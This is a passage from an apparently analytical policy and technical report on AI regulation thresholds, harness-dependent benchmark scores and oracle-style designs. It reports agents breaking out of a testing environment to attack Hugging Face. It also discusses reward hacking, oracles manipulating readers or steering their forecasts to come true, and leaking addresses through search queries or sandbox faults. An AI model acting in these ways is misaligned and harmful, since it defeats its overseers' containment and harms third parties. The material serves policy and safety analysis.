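To test the mechanisms, Ansari considers four parties who might try to defeat them, each at three levels of capability. The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it for customers, the end user sends the requests, and a fourth party fine-tunes the model or builds a harness around it. Each can cheat in different ways. For example, a deployer can lie about which model it is running, and a user can spread one large job over many accounts so that no account looks unusual.

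Ansari finds that the high readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into the model, but controls on the provider's platform can survive it. This is another reason to put an agent's limits in the harness or with the cloud provider.

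The ratings need some caution because Ansari assigned them alone and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty. The two agreed exactly on five, and the second rater was one step more pessimistic on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It drops to 0.53 if all disagreements count equally, whatever their size, and Ansari warns against reading much into a sample this small. The evidence also comes from four commercial vendors. The ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware, where many of the mechanisms lose their effect because no provider stands between the user and the model.

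### Most Claude models in 2026

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how many models a threshold covers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that some used considerably less.

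The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computation. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. A threshold of 10^26 alone could therefore miss highly capable models. Anthropic described that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

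McCandlish gave no accounting method with the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other training that follows pre-training. It is still unclear whether the figure also includes the computation used for synthetic data and for any larger model used as a teacher. Such omissions matter most for models near the threshold. A model reported at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross it if the count had left out 1.1 × 10^25, while a model reported at 3 × 10^25 would cross only if the count had left out most of the computation.

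McCandlish's claim includes the word "most", and Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that it is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. If they did, California's threshold would cover the company's strongest models and miss many of the rest. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover nearly all of them, since McCandlish's statement doesn't imply that any model used less than 10^25.

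The figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments regulate it, and no outsider has audited the figure. However, McCandlish concedes that publishing it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic can't confirm that belief because it can't see its rivals' records.

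backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. At the speeds assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 26,000 graphics processors for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 takes about 2,600. If companies can reach the frontier with smaller runs, inspectors have many more places to watch.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's reviews

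In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the compute threshold. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) points to another obstacle, the high bar for incidents that companies must report. SB 53 requires them to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, though deceiving the developer to get round safety controls can also qualify.

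Each of the two explanations suggests a different change to the law, and closing the gap reliably would take both. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more models, but an attack that injured nobody could still go unreported. A broader definition of an incident would not help if the model involved fell below the threshold.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Their non-binding report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals, which include state safety standards, mandatory outside testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was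 hurt, and the usual reporting deadline would drop from 15 days to two.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria, which include that a developer should be able to tell early whether the law covers it, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

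### Replacing or supplementing the line

The department's criteria are useful for comparing the alternatives. For agents, a further criterion is whether the test covers tools and long runs.

| What the rule would measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Covers tools and long runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chips and running time | No |
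| Company size | Yes | Mostly, from financial accounts | Yes, if the duties cover everything the company does |
| Capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Only if the tester includes them |
| Running speed | Not applicable, as it limits use | Partly, by whoever operates the machines | Yes, if outside machines count |
| Share of compute spent on AI research | Not applicable, as it limits use | Only with the company's records | Yes, but only for research |

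Lowering the threshold to 10^25 is the simplest change and would match the EU's. Combined with the existing revenue test, it would add few burdens for small companies. But if algorithms keep improving, the new threshold will also become outdated. Hooker recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes. The EU can do this, since the Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act.

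A rule based on company size doesn't depend on how efficient training is. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists possible tests alongside a 10^26 compute threshold, such as a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, or more than 500 staff working on AI. A company can't easily evade such tests by changing how its model gets its answers. But they would miss a small firm that runs someone else's model at great length, and could burden a large company whose models are harmless. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California still has to settle which companies to cover.

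Capability tests come closest to measuring what a safety law is meant to address, and recent evidence shows that a measure of training can be a poor substitute for them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an industry speed limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the figures below, which appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI.

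| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without changing the loss. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach an agent to maximize its score instead of doing the intended task. He would combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors based inside the companies.

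These figures are a strong argument against relying on pre-training loss but a weaker one against relying on training compute, because laws like SB 53 count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Capability tests also have weaknesses in law. A developer learns the result only after training, and the score depends on the harness and on how long the tester lets the model run.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposes limiting both the computation used to train a system and the speed at which it runs. The speed limit applies directly to a running agent. In the timetable job, the eight rented processors together ran at about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At an eighth of that speed, the same search would take 80 hours instead of ten and could reach the same timetable. A speed limit therefore gives people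 time to notice and intervene, without capping what an agent can eventually work out. Like a token cap, it has to cover all of a job's agents and machines together.

California's November report also includes a limit on use, but for AI companies rather than their customers. Developers would have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would count inference, because an agent that does research is a trained model in use. The measure resembles Dean and Larsen's proposed cap and has the same problem of classifying work by purpose. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the cap but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling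 their work.

How much of this becomes law may depend on timing. Wiblin notes that a bill passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses passed it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report's proposals on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown, but did not mention the cap.

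## Measuring what a system can do with its tools

Rules based on capability rely on scores, which depend on more than the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out. Scores reflect how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

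### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the context management that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

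ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
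| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

Comparisons between models should use the standard figure, because every model faces the same conditions. Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, instead compared 99.9 with 7.8, which are scores from different harnesses.

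The 99.9 per cent score shows what a developer can get from Astra with features that OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites it as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The score is the best of six results, and is so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish Astra from a better model.

ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added programs for combat and moving guards. Fu and colleagues distinguish such code from the model's own abilities and from the tools the harness supplies. Because an agent that writes tools can add to its tool set during a test, the tester should record whether tools from one task remain available in the next.

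### A procedure for testing

A tester who wants to know what each component contributes can work through five steps:

1. Fix the tasks and the scoring rule before the first run.
2. Change one component at a time, whether that is the model, the harness, a tool or the budget.
3. Spend real effort on getting the best performance from each combination, which testers call elicitation. This means reading failed runs, repairing faulty tools and improving the instructions, using practice tasks that are not in the test.
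4. Run each combination at several budgets and plot success against spending.
5. Publish the compute account with the score, including the runs that failed.

Changing one component at a time is hard because a harness is itself a bundle of choices. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The agents gave the model between 0 and 37 tools and used seven strategies for compacting the context. Comparing two complete harnesses shows which works better, but not why. To find out, the tester has to change one choice, such as the compaction strategy, and keep the others, including the tools and model, the same.

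Elicitation needs a limit, because a tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the score rises is partly fitting the set-up to the test. Making these adjustments on separate practice tasks reduces this risk. Comparing models also requires similar effort on each, while a safety test should put as much effort into the most worrying model as a capable misuser would.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) offers a good example of a budget that covers offloading. Each agent gets one A100 graphics processor, eight processor cores, ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens, and can check what remains at any time. The weights follow the cost of each kind of token:

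weighted tokens = uncached input + 0.1 × cached input + 2 × output

The agent may call its own model from inside a program, but those calls count against the budget. It can't call other models, so a later model can't score higher just because there are more models to call.

These details affect what a token budget means. With perfect caching, the earlier agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and reread 9.9 million uses 1.39 million weighted tokens. A test that counts all input and output tokens equally would record 10.1 million for the same work.

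### Dividing the credit between model and tools

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same tasks, with and without tools, and gets these invented results:

| | Without tools | With tools | Added by tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Model B | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| Added by using B instead of A | 15 points | 30 points | |

Going from model A without tools to model B with them adds 60 points. Changing only the model adds 15, and adding only the tools adds 30. The remaining 15 points appear only when both change:

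(80 − 35) − (50 − 20) = 15

Statisticians call this an interaction. It arises because model B is better at using the tools, so it can't be credited to the model or the tools alone. If the tools' supplier claims 45 points and model B's developer claims 30, their claims add up to 75 points, although the total gain was 60.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The tools multiplied A's score by 2.5 and B's by 2.3, so A's gain was slightly larger as a ratio. The tester should therefore publish all four scores.

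A small test may also be too noisy to detect an interaction. With 100 tasks, one attempt per task, and independent results in the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, so a measured interaction of 15 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces the error, and repeated attempts reduce it further.

ARC Prize's results show a much larger interaction. The Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort but 81 at low effort, so the effect of the harness varies with reasoning effort even for one model.

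### When the harness matters

In other tests the harness has made little difference to success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in either a simple ReAct loop or Triframe, which has subagents propose and rate several actions and then carries out the best one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these harnesses with the two commercial products, which their developers have tuned for their own models.

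In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Neither difference between harnesses is statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why it didn't do better.

The check also shows why elicitation has to include reading transcripts. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

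The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it because it doesn't test models inside them. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR had tested both. The objection still has some merit, because METR's agents work alone, while people usually use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds. A harness such as Claude Code could help a supervised agent much more than an unsupervised one.

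Systems with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

These results are consistent with ARC Prize's if a harness matters most when it removes something the model relies on. METR compared harnesses that already worked well for coding, while ARC Prize's standard harness leaves out reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to keep. A tester should therefore check how the developer expects a model to be run before concluding that the model is weak.

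### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how inference budgets affect benchmark results at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models on five benchmarks in the same simple harness, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the harness told the model whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other, it told the model only that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget beyond what published tests typically allow.

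| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

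The gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25 per cent.

Newer models solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. Testing at a single small token budget can therefore understate both a model's capability and the progress from older models to newer ones.

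Raising the token budget has a large effect in cybersecurity. AISI estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by how long they would take an expert. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

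AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million for some comparisons. It says that without the limit, the latest models succeed so often on its narrower tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. The low limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do, much as ARC Prize's standard harness does.

A plot of success against spending also shows when extra money is wasted. Irregular, a security firm that partners with AISI, suggests tracking cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this cost falls as budgets grow, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

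### FrontierMath Erdős at $300 and beyond

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of these, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The harness supplies subagents, lasting memory, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

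Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of them at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Astra solved some problems much more reliably than others. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. A single attempt will often miss problems like the last two. But repetition did not always help, as 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions.

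The 3 per cent result is suitable for comparing Astra with other models because they all had the same allowance. The five solutions are better evidence of what Astra can achieve, but they aren't comparable with another model's single run. The benchmark cost about $10,000 per solved problem and at least $44,000 across all attempts.

A test can miscount what a system spends. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. They recalculated every cost and removed one solution that had cost $405. But Astra had paced its work by the faulty meter, which showed about $160 spent when the real figure was $300, and they could not correct for that.

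The reported figure of roughly $20,000 for the run seems to count each attempt only up to $300. At actual prices, Astra's 68 attempts cost $36,000 to $38,000, which belongs in the account of compute used even though it doesn't affect the score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists these solutions separately from its own runs, so readers don't mistake a score at $300 per problem for the limit of what AI can solve.

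### Allowing for tools that don't exist yet

A model can also become more capable after the test because somebody builds a better tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured how much earlier improvements had added in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C, where C is the original model's training compute and C′ is the training compute that a model without the improvement would need in order to match the improved version.

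Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Toolformer, for example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training compute. Adapting a model this way typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, although some techniques made each use take 100 times as much compute.

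These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and usually had only a lower limit on each gain. When they extrapolated one gain on a mathematics benchmark, they got a factor of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. A gain in arithmetic from a calculator is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks. But given the range of the figures, it is unsafe to assume that future tools will add nothing.

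For larger budgets, a tester can extrapolate from the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope as

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate, cap is the largest budget tested, and g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 40 to 43 per cent as the budget goes from 5 million to 10 million tokens, g is about 10. If the slope continued, success would reach about 53 per cent at 100 million tokens. This can't predict the effect of a new kind of tool. No extrapolation from the standard harness would have predicted Astra's score in the Provider Adapter, since the cheapest setting there also had the highest score.

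Testers can sometimes imitate a missing tool, for example by telling a model whether its answer is right, as a perfect checking program would. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 points without it. The difference of about 16 points is an estimate of how much a perfect checker would raise scores on those questions.

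When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but translating the proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof relied on. As people add to the library, the same model might solve more problems.

Long projects with heavy tool support can also show what agents can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites a project in which Claude agents built a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. The project took weeks of agent time and an elaborate harness. Such projects have small samples and sometimes involve human help, so they are more useful for showing that agents can do a task than for estimating how often they succeed.

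Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin at a lower capability than the one that people consider dangerous. How wide it should be depends on how much the test misses and how much tools may improve before the next test:

trigger = dangerous level / (gain missed by the test × gain expected before the next test)

Suppose a developer considers a cyber horizon of 14 hours dangerous, tests models at 2.5 million tokens, and expects new tools to double the horizon before the next test. AISI's figures suggest that the measured horizon would be seven times longer at 50 million tokens, so protections should begin when the smaller test shows a horizon of 14 / (7 × 2) = 1 hour. If the developer tests at 50 million tokens instead, the factor of seven is no longer needed and the trigger rises to 7 hours, so fewer harmless models face restrictions. The larger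 test can be affordable. In AISI's earlier cyber tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, though a full evaluation needs many runs.

The factor of two is a guess, and the factor of seven may not hold for another model or field. The margin should be wider for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it if a later tool makes it dangerous. A developer that controls access can use a narrower margin if it retests the model whenever the harness, the tools or the budget changes substantially.

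### Can a system judge its own reach?

An agent can't be relied on to report when a new tool has made it more capable, because models can't always tell whether they have solved a task. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro they kept correct answers once they found them.

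A model in a new harness can also misjudge its situation. METR found that GPT-5 running in Codex often ended its work with an offer to a user who didn't exist. In a task that allowed only a few queries, Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. A model's expectations come largely from its training, which may not have included the tools it now has.

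A tool's failure to improve results today doesn't reliably predict its future value either. In a related benchmark, subagents and the offline library made no difference to accuracy compared with a basic agent. Adamczewski and Bloom included them anyway, because later models may make better use of them. Evaluators who see no benefit from a tool with one model could underestimate how far its successor would get with the same tool.

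A tester can measure how well an agent judges its own abilities by asking it, before each task, how likely it is to succeed, then changing the tools and asking again. Suppose model B correctly predicts 35 per cent success without tools, but predicts 50 per cent with them and achieves 80. It has underestimated the tools' effect by two-thirds. Such predictions could help an overseer decide which tasks to retest first, but the overseer shouldn't use them to set the safety margin, because the error is largest just after the tools change.

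## Keeping a question-answering system from acting when it runs code

A team that can't predict what its agent will be able to do with next year's tools may decide to let it only answer questions. The team would then ask the agent for a timetable, read the reply and send out the vans itself. People proposed such systems, called oracles, well before language models could rent computers, so we need to check whether the arguments for them still hold when the system runs programs to answer.

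### Oracles and tools

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an oracle as an AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They review ways of controlling one and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. Much of the danger lies in the answers, which a system with goals of its own could use to gain influence over people.

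The case for an oracle rests on several assumptions. Nothing leaves the system except the answer, and a person judges the answer before it leads to any action. The operators decide what data the system has and how much it can compute. Each question stands alone, so the system can't pursue a goal across many answers.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building a tool instead of an oracle. He thought that an oracle, as people usually described it, was an agent trapped in a box. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, which the user can ignore. Karnofsky argued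 that a program of this kind has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps, calculating and displaying, is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that both steps are harder than they look. The calculation can't score every possible action, so the result depends on how the program searches. On hard problems, the system also has to invent the search method. Proving that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding a computer algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer took another 15. Yudkowsky concludes that a planner meant to outdo people at such problems must do original computer science and write its own code.

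His other objection concerns how the system displays its answers. If a chess computer recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. To make the answer understandable, the system must predict how the reader will interpret each possible explanation and choose among them on that basis, so it is selecting words for their effect on a person.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to define the tool precisely using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it with a fixed routine that maximises nothing, and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's internal models need not contain anything a person would recognise. Even describing a plan's effects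 requires judgement, since every action has a vast number of them. If a plan for freeing up disk space erases the user's music, the system will mention this only if it has information that people care about music.

Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software often copes with these problems. Google Maps, for example, makes good predictions and explains them without showing its internal calculations. This is a fair reply for route planning but a weaker one for systems that nobody programmed step by step, and Karnofsky later gave it less weight. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said that he now took the risks of advanced AI more seriously. In the longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he explained that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools and that modern methods make a system's reasoning very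 hard to inspect, though he did not rule out the tool approach.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to turn into agents for two reasons. One is commercial, because a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. The other is that an agent can be more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which computations to run and what to learn from. The second reason applies to offloading because a system that decides which program to run next is already choosing actions, even if all of them help answer the question.

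### Oracles without a motive to manipulate

Two later designs keep the oracle and limit what it could gain or achieve by manipulating people. The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. To train one, the operators hide a small random share p of the answers from everyone and score only those, by comparing the answer a with the outcome y. The expected reward is then

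p × E[ S(a, y) | nobody reads a ]

where S is the score for accuracy. Since p is fixed, the oracle does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if it went unread, and it gains nothing by persuading anyone. If p is 1 per cent, the team loses one answer in a hundred. The method also needs outcomes that somebody can score without using the answer, such as journey times on a given day.

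The low-bandwidth oracle limits how much information an answer can carry. If a simple program prepares 1,000 timetables and the oracle only picks one, its answer carries about 10 bits. An answer that freely assigned 500 orders among ten vans would carry about 1,660 bits, which leaves much more room for a plan that nobody anticipated. The list limits the harm to that of its worst timetable, but it may not include the best one.

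Neither design controls programs that the oracle runs before it answers. The counterfactual oracle's reward ignores the effects of the answer but still depends on the outcome, so if the oracle's program can affect traffic or depots, the oracle can score well by making its forecast come true. Removing the motive to manipulate readers is therefore enough only if the program also can't affect what the oracle predicts.

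In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) try to remove the goals altogether. Their proposed Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI would not start by looking for the best action. The team might ask it for the probability that a given timetable will break a road restriction. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates whether another agent's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

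A harness could still turn such a system into part of an agent. The harness could query the model for the step most likely to cut delivery costs, carry out that step and query again. The model would only estimate probabilities, but the model and harness together would pursue a goal. So whether a system only answers questions depends on everything connected to it, including the software that receives its answers.

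### Five versions of the timetable question

The team asks, "Which timetable delivers every order on time at the lowest cost?" The system can have more or less freedom in working out the answer. The last column applies the earlier test, which is based on effects, not purpose.

| What the system may use | Assumption that fails | Has it begun to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | The team can judge the answer by reading it | No, apart from answering |
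| A program in a sealed sandbox | The operators chose the calculation | No, while the seal holds |
| Read-only web access | The data are fixed and only the answer gets out | Yes, because its queries reach other people's computers |
| Files that it saves | Each question stands alone | Yes, on its own later answers |
| Rented machines and new agents | The operators set the resources | Yes, plainly |

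A text-only system reads the orders and writes its reasoning and a timetable. Apart from using the provider's processors, it affects nothing until the team reads the answer. The weak point is the team's judgement, because nobody can check 500 deliveries by eye and a confident explanation may lead the team to approve a bad timetable. A separate program that checks delivery times and costs helps more than a longer explanation.

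The system now writes code that runs as a sealed program on copies of the files and returns a result. In Karnofsky's tool, programmers wrote the calculation and could separate it from the display, whereas here the system writes a new calculation for every question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply suggested in 2012 that a system that writes programs for its own experiments would be much more effective, and potentially much riskier, than a chess program with a fixed search.

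A question-answering system that runs code has not begun to act as long as its sandbox stays isolated. But it can use that code to look for faults in the sandbox, whereas a text-only system has no direct way to attack the computer it runs on. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with agents that broke out of a testing environment.

**Read-only web access.** Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool might have to act to collect data. He answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a predetermined set of safe actions for collecting more, such as calls to a Google service. If it needed anything else, it would explain why and a person would decide. He would remove some of the human checks as experience showed that they were unnecessary.

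Open web access is much broader than that. A system with "read-only" access can't post or buy anything, but the URLs it requests and the words it searches for still leave the sandbox. At 60 characters each, 500 customers' addresses would fit into 300 searches of 100 characters. Some badly built sites also change a record when anyone opens a link, so a request meant to read a booking could cancel it. The system is therefore already acting when it uses the web, although most of its actions will be trivial. Web pages can also contain text written to steer the system. An offline copy of the relevant pages avoids the outgoing queries and lets the team inspect the text beforehand, though it may be out of date.

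If the system can save files for later runs, its answers are no longer independent. Suppose it records that a bridge has no weight limit. Every later timetable may rely on this note, even if nobody asks about the bridge again. The system can also use saved files to continue one search across many questions. Even when the counterfactual oracle's answer is hidden from people, the next run can still read the saved file.

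Reading a stored table does not cause this problem if the team wrote or checked the table and the system can't change it. The harness can also let the system propose new entries for a person to approve before the next question.

**Renting machines and starting agents.** Once the system can rent machines and start agents, it can spend the team's money and leave work running after it answers, so it has plainly begun to act. Its authority to obtain more resources matters here, rather than the amount of computation, which could be the same in a sealed system. For example, the team could provide that computation by reserving eight graphics processors in advance, connecting them only to the sandbox and shutting them down after ten hours. Similarly, 20 subagents that share one budget and have no tools outside the sandbox have no more effect outside it than 20 runs of a program.

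### When the program searches for a goal

An optimisation program pursues a goal in the sense that it searches for the candidate with the best score. That doesn't make it dangerous by itself, and the timetable job requires this kind of search. The team should ask what the candidates are and what the score measures.

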